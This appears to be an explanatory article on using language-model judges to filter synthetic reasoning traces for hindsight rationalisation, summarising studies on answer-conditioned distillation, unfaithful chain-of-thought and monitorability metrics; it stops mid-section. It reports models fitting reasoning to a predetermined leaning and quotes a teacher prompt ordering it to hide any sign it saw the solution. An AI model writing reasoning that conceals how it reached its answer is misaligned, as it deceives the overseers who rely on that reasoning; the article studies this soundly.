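# Using language models to judge synthetic reasoning traces for hindsight rationalisation

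## What are synthetic reasoning traces, and why do some contain hindsight?

A reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. A synthetic trace is one written by a model rather than a person. Developers collect synthetic traces in large numbers to train other models. The model that writes the traces is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. One model can be both, learning from its own output.

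A trace dataset consists of triples: a question Q, its answer A, and a trace R that a teacher wrote for it. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) defines the data in this way and lists open collections of the kind, among them s1K, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts. The usual way to train on them is supervised fine-tuning. The student receives Q, and the training procedure adjusts its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to each successive token of R (a token is a word or a piece of one). In symbols, training minimises

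−Σₜ log p(rₜ | Q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁),

where rₜ is the t-th token of the trace. The sum gives an unexplained guess the same standing as a careful step. Both are text for the student to imitate.

*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a much smaller model from Alibaba, as the student. It samples several responses to each question and keeps about 435,000 after removing those that were too long or contained tool calls or repeated text. That is too many to read by hand, so developers sort traces automatically.

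The most common sorting rule is a correctness filter, which keeps a trace only if its final answer matches the reference answer or, for programming tasks, if its code passes the tests. The rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it doesn't check the reasoning, so some developers add a separate check for that. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes removing responses with wrong final answers, then those that "clearly indicate guesswork without adequate reasoning". The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes filtering by answer first and then by reasoning, for a model that also handles images.

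A judge filter uses a language model for this second check. The model grades each trace against written criteria, and a rule, usually a score threshold, determines whether to keep the trace. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) gives an example from a related kind of data, records of AI agents carrying out tasks. A GLM-5.2 judge passed 2,871 of 4,413 generated records and faulted 385 as unnatural or "meta-level". A second judge, GPT-6 Sol, reached the same overall decision on 91% of a random sample of 100. This suggests that the choice between these two judges matters little, but it doesn't show that either is right, since both could make the same mistakes.

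### Why a teacher sees the answer

A teacher that works from the question alone often fails on hard problems, and a correctness filter discards its failed attempts. An early and influential way round this comes from *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *STaR* began with GPT-J (a model with 6 billion parameters), a few worked examples, and a large set of questions that had answers but no reasoning. The model wrote a trace and an answer for each question. The researchers kept the traces that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle, using the improved model to write the new traces. The cycle eventually stalled because problems the model never solved never contributed training examples.

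To fix this, they added a step they called rationalization. For each failed problem, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, asked the model for reasoning in the usual style, and kept the reasoning if it ended at that answer. They then deleted the hint before training, so the model appeared to have reached the answer without help. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each, accuracy was 68.8% without this step and 72.5% with it. On two-digit addition, one round of training with hints raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%. On grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%, which the researchers did not consider substantial. These uneven gains were for a small model from 2022, and later experiments on stronger models found that training on such traces can do harm.

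Zelikman and colleagues also considered sampling more attempts with more randomness until one came out right, but this worked less well than showing the model the answer. More random sampling produced more traces in which bad reasoning happened to reach a correct answer, and models trained on those traces did not generalise. So on a hard problem, a hint can produce a usable trace with less computation than many attempts without one.

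The appendix to Zelikman and colleagues' paper, however, shows that a correct final answer can conceal bad reasoning. Asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that learning about science would increase knowledge, and therefore chose "increased knowledge". In a run where some training examples still contained hints, the model was asked about a man who bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. It wrote that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, then concluded "train station", which was the hinted answer. Both answers were correct, so a filter that checks only the final answer would keep both traces. It would also pass one in five blind guesses on questions with five options. Zelikman and colleagues described filtering out bad reasoning in tasks where guessing often succeeds as an open problem, and using a language model as a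 judge is one attempt to solve it.

Developers also show a teacher model the answer when nobody has written the reasoning down. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that expert-checked question-answer pairs are abundant but the derivations connecting them are scarce. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) uses data of this type, where each question has evidence and a verified answer but no reference reasoning. Some closed models return only an answer or a short summary, and in *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) writes the missing trace from that output.

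Researchers who distrust showing a model the answer may still do it when they have no reasoning traces to start from. In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue at length against teachers that can see the answer. But they had 405 biology training questions whose supplied "reasoning" only named the correct option, and 3,846 tool-use examples that contained commands but no reasoning. They gave a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, each question with its verified answer, asked it for a faithful derivation, and used a program to re-attach the correct answer afterwards.

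The amount a teacher sees can vary. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), the teacher first tries alone, and the procedure reveals more only when the attempt stalls and less when it makes progress. A judge then assesses the result several times, and the result is kept only if the judge accepts it every time, on the ground that a single judgment from a strong model is too unreliable to admit a training example. The judge reads the written solution without the reasoning that came before it. This is a sensible way to test the solution, but it means the judge cannot detect hindsight in the reasoning.

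### Two distributions

Answer-blind generation samples a trace from P(R|Q), the distribution of traces given only the question. Answer-conditioned generation samples from P(R|Q,A), where the prompt also contains the answer and a request to reach it. After training, the student model has to work through new questions without being given the answers. Training it on traces from P(R|Q,A) therefore means training it to reproduce text that was generated with access to information it won't have.

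One example problem is to find the positive root of x² − 5x − 84 = 0. If the roots are whole numbers, their product is −84 and their sum is 5, so a model writing an answer-blind trace can search the factor pairs of 84 for two numbers that differ by 5. The numbers 1 and 84 differ by 83, 2 and 42 by 40, 3 and 28 by 25, 4 and 21 by 17, 6 and 14 by 8, and 7 and 12 by 5. The equation therefore factors as (x − 12)(x + 7) = 0, and the positive root is 12.

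A hindsight trace for the same problem reads "Consider x = 12. Then 144 − 60 − 84 = 0, so the answer is 12." Every statement in it is true, so a correctness filter keeps both traces, but this one doesn't explain where 12 came from. This is hindsight rationalisation, reasoning that justifies an answer already known or chosen instead of deriving it (many papers say "post-hoc rationalisation"). A student model that trains on it learns to write "consider x = 12" with only the equation to go on. If the next problem is x² − 3x − 88 = 0, the student can reuse the factor search from the other trace to find 8 and 11, whereas the hindsight trace only teaches it to state a number.

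In work on trace generation, P(R|Q,A) means that the teacher had the answer in its prompt while writing the trace. Filtering finished traces by their answer also gives a distribution conditional on A, in the ordinary sense of probability theory. Suppose a teacher writes a hundred answer-blind traces for the equation and a correctness filter keeps those whose final answer is 12. The remaining traces follow P(R|Q) reweighted by how likely each trace is to end at A. But the teacher wrote all of them without being given A, and any searching it did is still in the text, so selecting by the answer afterwards does not by itself put hindsight into a trace.

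### Provenance, dependence and appearance

Discussions of hindsight often conflate three questions about a trace: whether the writer could see the answer (provenance), whether the answer influenced the text (dependence), and whether the text reads as a derivation (appearance). The log of prompts settles provenance. Dependence is counterfactual, because it concerns what the writer would have written if the prompt had shown a different answer or none. A judge that receives only a question and a trace must rely on appearance. It looks for hindsight cues, which are features of the text that suggest the writer knew the answer, such as stating it before offering any support.

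A trace's text does not reliably show whether the teacher saw the answer. A teacher with the answer, 12, in its prompt can write out the whole search through the factor pairs, and a teacher without it may try 12 early by luck or from memory. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares traces that one model, Qwen3-8B, wrote for the same 935 mathematics problems with and without the answer in the prompt. The answer-first rate, the share of traces that state the final answer within the first 20% of the reasoning, was 47.4% for the answer-conditioned traces and 26.6% for the answer-blind ones. A judge relying on this cue alone would therefore miss more than half of the answer-conditioned traces and wrongly flag over a quarter of the answer-blind ones.

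Testing whether a teacher's reasoning depends on the answer it was given requires changing that answer. If the prompt contains 14 instead of 12, a teacher that derives its answer should still reach 12, while one that rationalises will reach 14. Ma and colleagues ran this test on a small model. When shown a randomly chosen wrong answer, the model ended at that answer in 59.1% of 44 science questions and 62.5% of 40 biology questions, where chance would give 13% to 14%. The samples are small and the model is weak, so the exact rates should not be given much weight, but the gap is too wide to be an accident. In roughly four cases out of ten, the model did not end at the wrong answer it was shown.

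Whether a visible answer steers the teacher model's reasoning seems to depend largely on the wording of the prompt. When Lee and colleagues left the correct answer visible but replaced the request to reach it with a neutral instruction, students trained on the resulting traces scored only 0.7 to 1.3 points below students trained on answer-blind traces. When the prompt included the request, the gap was 16.2 points. Student scores are indirect evidence of what steered the teacher, but a difference this large makes it hard to treat seeing the answer and being steered by it as the same thing. Peng and colleagues point out that a teacher can also consult the answer at each step without any telltale words appearing in the trace, so the absence of such words does not show that the trace was free of steering.

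Steering can also occur when the prompt contains no answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions that reverse each other, such as whether X lies south of Y and whether Y lies south of X. The correct answer is yes for exactly one question in each pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked the reverse, it ignored the hemispheres, argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. Each trace looks reasonable on its own, and the inconsistency shows only when the two are compared. The model gave the wrong answer to the reversed question in 126 of 200 attempts.

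Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pattern as the model first leaning towards yes or no, then fitting its reasoning to that leaning. They put 4,834 such pairs to each model and counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to that type of question leaned at least 5 points towards yes or no, and it did worse on the question whose correct answer went against the leaning. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024, rationalised on 13.49% of pairs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, did so on 0.04%, or two pairs, with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and the questions are short factual comparisons, so neither rate transfers to a present-day teacher model writing mathematics.

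The researchers acknowledge that the causal reading is also unproven. Rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and different facts could lead to different answers without any rationalising. But they also found evidence against this explanation. Models sometimes kept their facts for one wording and altered them for the other, and the leaning was partly detectable in a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning.

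If that reading is right, a teacher may not derive the answer even when the prompt leaves it out. It may recall 12 from a textbook exercise in its training data, or settle on it early, and then write towards it. This complicates any test of a judge in which traces are labelled by whether the prompt included the answer. The test would label such a trace "clean" and count the judge's correct objection as a false alarm.

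## Does training on hindsight traces do harm?

Two trace datasets usually differ in many ways, including their problems, teacher and trace length, so if a student performs worse after training on one of them, that is poor evidence that hindsight is the cause. Lee and colleagues removed most of these differences by having one model, Qwen3-8B, write both answer-blind and answer-conditioned traces for the same mathematics problems. They sampled two traces of each kind per problem, kept the first that ended at the correct answer, and used only the 935 problems with such a trace of each kind. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of traces with identical settings, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

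On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% before this training. The student trained on answer-blind traces averaged 95.1%, and the student trained on answer-conditioned traces averaged 78.9%. Lee and colleagues call this 16.2-point difference the penalty. Every trace in both sets ended at the right answer, so filtering out traces with wrong answers could not have prevented it.

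The penalty grew with difficulty. It was 4.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and about 20 points on the two hardest of the five levels in MATH-500. On 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, the answer-blind student scored 71.7% and the answer-conditioned student 44.4%.

With 935 examples, batches of 48 and a single pass through the data, each student received about 20 weight updates. Such a large drop in performance after so little training looks more like a change in habit than a loss of mathematical knowledge.

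The answer-conditioned traces were also shorter, by about 5,800 characters on average, and training on short traces might make a student model stop reasoning too soon. To test this, the researchers cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, kept the correct final answer, and trained another student on these shortened traces. That student scored 95.0%, so length does not explain the lower score of the student trained on answer-conditioned traces.

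The student trained on the shorter, answer-conditioned traces wrote longer traces when tested than the answer-blind student, averaging about 17,900 characters per problem compared with 13,900. It also failed to answer within the 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. On problems that both students answered, it was still 9.5 points less accurate.

For code, the answer in the prompt was a reference program, and the correctness filter kept a trace if its code passed the tests. After training on 379 problems, the answer-conditioned student passed 58.8% of MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, against 68.3% for the answer-blind student. On the similar HumanEval+, the scores were 63.6% and 72.8%. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because the answer-conditioned student did worse in all three runs but the MBPP+ gap varied from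 5.3 to 11.9 points. The HumanEval+ gap was only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

Lee and colleagues found no penalty on two multiple-choice tests. The answer-conditioned student scored 54.0% against 54.8% on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and 40.2% against 37.6% on GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. Their explanation is that such tests require selecting an option, not deriving an answer. This fits MMLU better than GPQA-Diamond, where many physics and chemistry questions take several steps of working.

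### What early answers contribute

To find out which traces cause the penalty, Lee and colleagues used the answer-first rate. For a set of traces C, they define it as

AFR(C) = (1/|C|) Σ 1[pos(c) < 0.2],

where the sum runs over every trace c in C, and pos(c) is the position of the first mention of the final answer, as a fraction of the length of the reasoning. The bracketed term equals 1 if that position is below 0.2 and 0 otherwise. If a trace of 20,000 characters first mentions the answer at character 3,000, its position is 0.15 and it counts as answer-first.

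The early-mention rates given above for the two kinds of trace differ by 20.8 points. The answer appears within the first 5% of the reasoning in 41.9% of the answer-conditioned traces and 13.3% of the answer-blind ones. Because answer-blind traces sometimes mention the answer early too, the difference between the two rates on the same problems is more informative than either rate alone.

The researchers next divided the answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that stated it late or not at all, and trained a separate student on each group. Problems with early answers might simply make worse training material, so they also trained students on the answer-blind traces for the same two groups of problems. In the first run, the scores on MATH-500 were:

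| Training traces | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Penalty (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Problems whose answer-conditioned trace states the answer early | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| Problems whose answer-conditioned trace states it late or never | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

The two answer-blind students scored almost the same, so the problems did not cause the gap. Subtracting the small difference between their scores leaves an effect of (86.2 − 64.2) − (94.8 − 94.0) = 21.2 points for early answers. This first-run effect is larger than the three-run average of 16.9 points, but the effect was substantial in every run.

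Lee and colleagues then ran a more precise test, deleting only the line that first stated the answer from each of the 438 early-answer traces. That line was typically about 300 characters, or 1.4% of the trace. A student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points.

This result complicates their account of the harm. They see the traces as backward reasoning from a known answer, and the early statement as a symptom of it. If backward reasoning throughout the trace caused most of the damage, deleting one line should not have repaired so much of it. A simpler reading is that the early statement itself teaches the student to commit to an answer before working it out, and that the rest of the text was mostly usable even though the teacher wrote it with the answer in view. That would help a judge, because an early answer is easy to spot. But the edited traces still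 left the student 5.2 points behind, and traces without an early answer carried a penalty of 8.6, so some of the harm has no obvious marker.

The answer-conditioned student also picked up some of the habit of stating its answer early. On 387 problems that the original model and both students solved, it did so 45.2% of the time, against 35.8% for the answer-blind student. Part of this gap arises because its traces are longer, so the first fifth of each contains more text. When the researchers instead counted early answers within a fixed number of characters, the gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

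### Other models

If early answers cause the penalty, a model whose traces change more when it is given the answer should show a larger penalty after training on them. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight models, training each on its own traces. The second column below gives the rise in the answer-first rate when the prompt includes the answer and asks the model to reach it. The other columns give accuracy on MATH-500 and the penalty.

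| Model | Rise in answer-first rate (points) | Before training | After answer-blind training | After answer-conditioned training | Penalty (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
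| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

The correlation between the rise and the penalty is 0.96, based on only eight models (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.99). For four of the models, the researchers recorded a predicted penalty before evaluating the students. All four predictions were too low, by 0.2 to 5.4 points, but they ranked the models correctly. A developer could therefore estimate the risk from a sample of a teacher's traces before training a student on them.

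Lee and colleagues left out Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise (45.5 points), because both of its students collapsed to below 5% accuracy. The relationship is therefore untested above a rise of about 27 points. Six of the eight rows in the table also come from a single training run.

The penalty can also occur when a different model writes the student's traces. For a Qwen3-8B student, it was 14.8 points when Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote the traces and 10.2 points when GLM-Z1-9B wrote them. The results varied much more between runs when Qwen3-8B wrote traces for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, with penalties of 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points in three runs.

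These results all come from one preprint, whose largest model has 14 billion parameters, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to much larger models. The main comparison also includes only problems that the teacher could solve without help, whereas in practice developers mostly show a teacher the answer after it has failed. On problems the teacher can already solve, answer-conditioning adds no new material and can only do harm.

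Lee and colleagues tested the more realistic case by copying the *STaR* procedure. They trained one student on the answer-blind successes alone, and another on those successes plus answer-conditioned traces for the failed problems. With Qwen3-8B, the added traces made up 45.8% of the second set and lowered the score from 95.2% to 91.2%. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they made up 27.6% and lowered the score from 92.2% to 90.7%. These losses are much smaller than 16.2 points, perhaps because the extra problems also taught the students something.

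In the original *STaR* experiments, the same step improved GPT-J's performance. The two findings are compatible because GPT-J was a weak reasoner that could learn a lot from even a poor worked example, whereas Qwen3-8B already solved most of the test problems, so poor examples could make its reasoning worse.

### The request to reach the answer

The penalty nearly disappears when a neutral instruction replaces the request to reach the answer. Lee and colleagues also tested a request to derive the answer first.

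| Request, with the answer visible | MATH-500 accuracy | Penalty (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Write reasoning that reaches the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive the answer first, and state it only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| First neutral wording | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Second neutral wording | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Asking for a derivation removed nearly three-quarters of the penalty. The researchers used a slightly different training procedure for the neutral versions to save memory. An answer-blind student trained the same way scored 96.2% in one run. Against that score, the neutral penalties would be 2.5 and 1.9 points, so most of the harm would still come from the request.

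This conclusion holds for a teacher that sees a final answer, but may not extend to one that sees a complete solution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B different amounts of help on 100 problems that it usually failed, and counted words that often express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". Without help, its responses averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 of these words. When the prompt contained a full solution, including the reasoning behind it, the averages fell to 1,873 tokens and 8.8 words. When the prompt contained only the short final write-up of that solution, they were 12,036 and 159.8. In both cases, the model was asked only to solve the original question correctly. Seeing an answer with a brief explanation barely changed how the model wrote, while seeing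 the full reasoning gave it something to condense.

Training on the condensed traces greatly reduced accuracy. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model separately on 800 correct responses written without help and on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view. Before training, the model scored 92.2% on MATH-500 and 54.8% on AIME 2024. Those scores fell to 90.9% and 51.0% after training on the unaided responses, and to 65.5% and 20.2% after training on the responses written with the solution in view.

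The researchers attribute this to the loss of expressed uncertainty. A phrase such as "wait, is that right?" can lead a model to catch its own mistake, and a teacher that has the solution rarely needs one. But the unaided responses were about six times as long as the aided ones, and the comparison did not control for length. Lee and colleagues' length control only partly addresses this problem, because their answer-conditioned traces were just about a quarter shorter than the answer-blind ones.

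Two other experiments tested the role of uncertainty more directly. Kim and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, without showing it solutions, and penalised it for using ten of the uncertainty words. Its responses became shorter and its accuracy fell, though by less than when it learned from a teacher that had the solution. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) told models to reason without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each one on 800 of its own correct traces written in this style. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 16.7% to 3.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 13.3% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The test has only 30 problems, so the first model went from solving five to solving one, and the second from four to two. These falls are consistent with Kim and colleagues' result, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

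Kim and colleagues also tried to repair the traces by asking the teacher to solve the problem from scratch, in full detail and with plenty of uncertainty, while leaving the complete solution in the prompt. Its responses grew only to 3,098 tokens and 31.4 uncertainty words, and students that learned from this teacher still lost much of their accuracy. Lee and colleagues had far more success with a similar request when the teacher saw only the final answer. This is probably because a model given only the answer still has to work out most of the solution, while a model given a worked solution can follow it line by line whatever the prompt asks for.

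A teacher that can see the solution does not always make the student worse. Kim and colleagues mainly studied self-distillation, in which the student writes a response and a copy of the same model that can see the solution supplies the probabilities for each next token. In earlier work by other researchers, this method had improved accuracy on chemistry questions and shortened responses. The chemistry questions came in only six types, which appeared in both training and testing, so a student could do well by learning a short routine for each. The mathematics tests contained unfamiliar kinds of problem, which call for more exploration.

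Ma and colleagues used a related method and also found small gains rather than harm. Showing the teacher the correct answer raised student scores by 2.0 points in science and 0.3 in mathematics, while giving it a specially trained prompt instead raised them by 9.9 and 8.1. On this evidence, the main drawback of showing the teacher the answer was that students improved less than they could have.

### When flawed traces still help

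In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that a model can score higher after training on reasoning traces that end in wrong answers than after training on correct solutions written by people, which suggests that training does not require sound reasoning. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, on traces from the larger Gemma-2-27B-IT. On GSM8K, the small model reached 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after training on model traces with correct answers, and 40% after training on model traces with wrong answers. On MATH-500, the corresponding scores were 17%, 23% and 19%. These are the best scores reached at any point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate performance for every dataset.

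The reasoning in traces with wrong answers was often mostly sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with wrong answers and ten with correct answers, all from the Gemma teacher. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor faults, while four of the correct-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. In one of those four, the model counted some course combinations twice and reached the correct total by luck. A student model can learn a good method from a trace with one arithmetic slip.

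This tolerance has limits. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, Gemma-2-2B reached 36% after training on correct traces and 16% after training on wrong ones. The researchers also had the teacher write thoroughly flawed solutions to the MATH training problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct traces. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 18% when a quarter of the examples were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three-quarters and 8% when all were.

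None of this contradicts Lee and colleagues. The ordinary wrong-answer traces came from a teacher that attempted the problem and made a mistake. They still show a student how to search for an answer, whereas many answer-conditioned traces reach the correct answer without showing how to find it.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) present a harder case in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, because their incorrect traces contained no useful reasoning. They wrote two-step traces by rule for questions about short passages. The first step named the type of question, and the second quoted the relevant fact. The incorrect traces had a wrong type and an irrelevant fact, but always kept the correct final answer. On CoTemp QA, which asks about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on incorrect traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones.

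The other results were mixed. Correct traces gave better results on MS MARCO, a set of real search queries, by 6.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.8 for Llama-3.2-1B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, also did slightly better with correct traces on CoTemp QA. But on CoTemp QA and on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises, students trained on questions and answers alone always beat those trained on correct traces. The students may not have needed traces for these questions, which would explain why the accuracy of the traces made little difference. The experiment therefore has little bearing on long mathematical derivations, where reaching the answer depends mostly on the trace.

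Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate traces for clarity. The participants gave the lowest ratings to the long, meandering traces of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, yet training on those traces gave the highest accuracy for all but one of the models tested. They rated the rule-written traces highest, but students trained on those were the least accurate. A judge whose criteria reward tidy, readable reasoning may therefore discard some of the most useful training examples. Kim and colleagues also observed tidy reasoning when a teacher already had the solution.

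### Can closeness to the student explain these results?

Chandra and colleagues propose that students learn best from text that resembles their own. One measure of this is perplexity,

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(rₜ | Q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)),

where T is the number of tokens in the trace and p is the probability that the student gives each token before training. A low value means that the student finds the trace unsurprising. On this account, hindsight traces do harm because a student that sees only the question would be unlikely to write them.

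Several results are consistent with this. When Chandra and colleagues had a model paraphrase the human solutions, the solutions' perplexity fell slightly, from 3.996 to 3.873, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 17% to 20%. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025), lower perplexity went with better results across many tasks and models, and predicted them better than trace length did. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a model kept its accuracy when trained on its own freshly sampled responses, but lost much of it when trained on larger batches it had written some time before.

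But the content of a trace matters as well as how familiar it is to the student. In Chandra and colleagues' experiment, the thoroughly flawed traces were about as familiar as the correct ones, with an initial training loss of 0.59 against 0.57. The human solutions were much less familiar, with an initial loss of 0.86, yet the student trained on them reached 17% accuracy, against 8% for the flawed traces.

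Lee and colleagues' table also supports this. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 77.8% to 65.8% after training on its own answer-blind traces, which should be about as close to its usual output as training data can be. That was a single run, but it shows that training on familiar text can still do harm. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that the best traces are neither too similar to what the student would write nor too different from it.

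The effect of deleting one line is the hardest result to explain by average closeness. Removing 1.4% of a trace can barely change its overall similarity to the student's own writing, yet it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Closeness could still matter at particular tokens. In the quadratic example, a student given only x² − 5x − 84 = 0 is unlikely to begin with "consider x = 12", although it might easily predict every later line of the check. One unlikely number hardly changes an average over thousands of tokens. Testing this would require measuring how predictable each token is with and without the answer in the prompt, then training on traces that differ only where those two measurements diverge.

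## What is the judge asked to look for?

Asking a judge to look only for an early, unsupported answer is unreliable, as the answer-first rates showed, even if such answers cause much of the damage. The judge's verdict also depends on what else is in its prompt, especially whether the prompt includes the answer.

### What the judge reads

The simplest arrangement gives the judge the question and the trace. This puts it in roughly the student's position, so it can consider whether someone with only the question and the preceding lines could have written the next one. But a strong judge can solve x² − 5x − 84 = 0 immediately, so "consider x = 12" may seem obvious to it rather than unexplained. The trace also ends with its answer, so a judge that has read all of it already knows the answer when it assesses the beginning. A developer could show the judge the trace in parts and collect a verdict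 on each part before revealing the next, but this would take many more calls.

Adding the correct answer to the judge's prompt makes some cues easier to find. Suppose a long physics trace introduces a constant of 0.37 near the top without explanation. A judge given the final answer, 0.37, can spot the match, which a judge without it may miss. But a sound derivation also moves towards the correct answer, so a judge given that answer may mistake ordinary progress for steering towards a known answer.

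Peng and colleagues used both arrangements and scored them separately. In one pass, the judge saw the query and the trace and scored "self-contained derivation", meaning whether the trace could stand on its own. In the other, it also saw the answer and scored "post-hoc dependence", meaning how answer-driven the trace appeared. Good traces score high on derivation and low on dependence. The paper doesn't print the prompts, so it is unclear how the judge was supposed to tell an answer-driven trace from one that was merely correct.

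Separate scores for incompleteness and answer-driven reasoning make sense because either fault can occur without the other. A careless solver that never saw the answer may skip half the argument, while a teacher that saw the answer can still write a complete trace. A single score for "good reasoning" would not distinguish these cases.

The "answer" in this study was usually a whole reply to an open-ended chat query. Such a reply may contain a dozen claims, and some of them will naturally appear early in a trace that plans the reply. The point where the answer first appears is therefore much harder to identify than in a mathematics problem with a numerical answer.

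A judge given the reference answer can also check for problems other than hindsight. Peng and colleagues gave another judge the question, the reference answer and the trace, and asked only whether the trace was heading for the same kind of reply as the reference. It scored a trace 5 if the request, stance and type of output clearly matched, 3 if the match was plausible but ambiguous, and 1 if they differed. This was meant to catch traces that avoided copying the answer by drifting off the subject. Between 98.9% and 99.6% of traces from the four main prompting methods passed. A trace could pass whether it derived the reply or copied it.

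Another option is to show the judge two traces for the same question and ask which one better derives its answer. The difficulty of the question then affects both traces equally, and the judge needs no fixed standard for how much explanation is enough. But the judge will pick one even when both traces are rationalisations or when neither is.

### Cues and false alarms

Six hindsight cues cover most of what a judge could reasonably look for in the text. Honest traces can trigger every one of them.

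| Cue | Why it suggests hindsight | An honest trace that also triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer comes before any support | Nothing in the text so far could have produced it | A solver announces a guess, then works the problem out in full |
| A choice comes with no reason | The writer may have chosen it because it leads to the answer | A solver completes the square by adding 25/4, a routine step that few people stop to justify |
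| The trace checks a value but never derives it | Checking requires the answer but no method for finding it | A solver substitutes each option of a multiple-choice question in turn |
| There is no search | A writer without the answer would have had to try several possibilities | A solver uses a formula that gives the answer directly |
| The trace mentions a supplied solution | The question contains no such solution | The question says "show that 12 is a root", and the trace refers to the given value |
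| There is a gap between steps | A writer who knows the destination can skip the route | A fluent solver writes √361 = 19 without any working |

The quadratic example shows why a missing search is weak evidence of hindsight rationalisation. The quadratic formula gives x = (5 + √(25 + 336))/2 = (5 + 19)/2 = 12, with no candidates to try and no false starts. A judge told to look for exploration in every trace would mark down this complete derivation. Exploration is reasonable to expect when a problem has no standard method, so the criterion has to refer to the kind of problem.

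Mention of a supplied solution is the strongest of these cues, because a writer who hasn't seen the answer has little reason to refer to one. It is also the easiest to remove, because a developer can tell the teacher to hide it. One of Peng and colleagues' prompts told the teacher that it was "strictly forbidden from displaying ANY discernible signs that you have peeked", and threatened it with punishment if the solution leaked.

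Published filters often state their criteria in only a few words. For instance, the Qwen3 developers' rule against guesswork without adequate reasoning covers a bare "the answer is 12". It is less clear whether the rule covers "consider x = 12" followed by a correct substitution, since the substitution is reasoning and shows that 12 is a root.

### Gaps, and whose gaps they are

A judge that looks for missing steps needs instructions on who is supposed to supply them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a judge score traces from tasks the model solved correctly on two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility is how well a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains "all the reasoning the model needed to produce its final output". A trace in the wrong language can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

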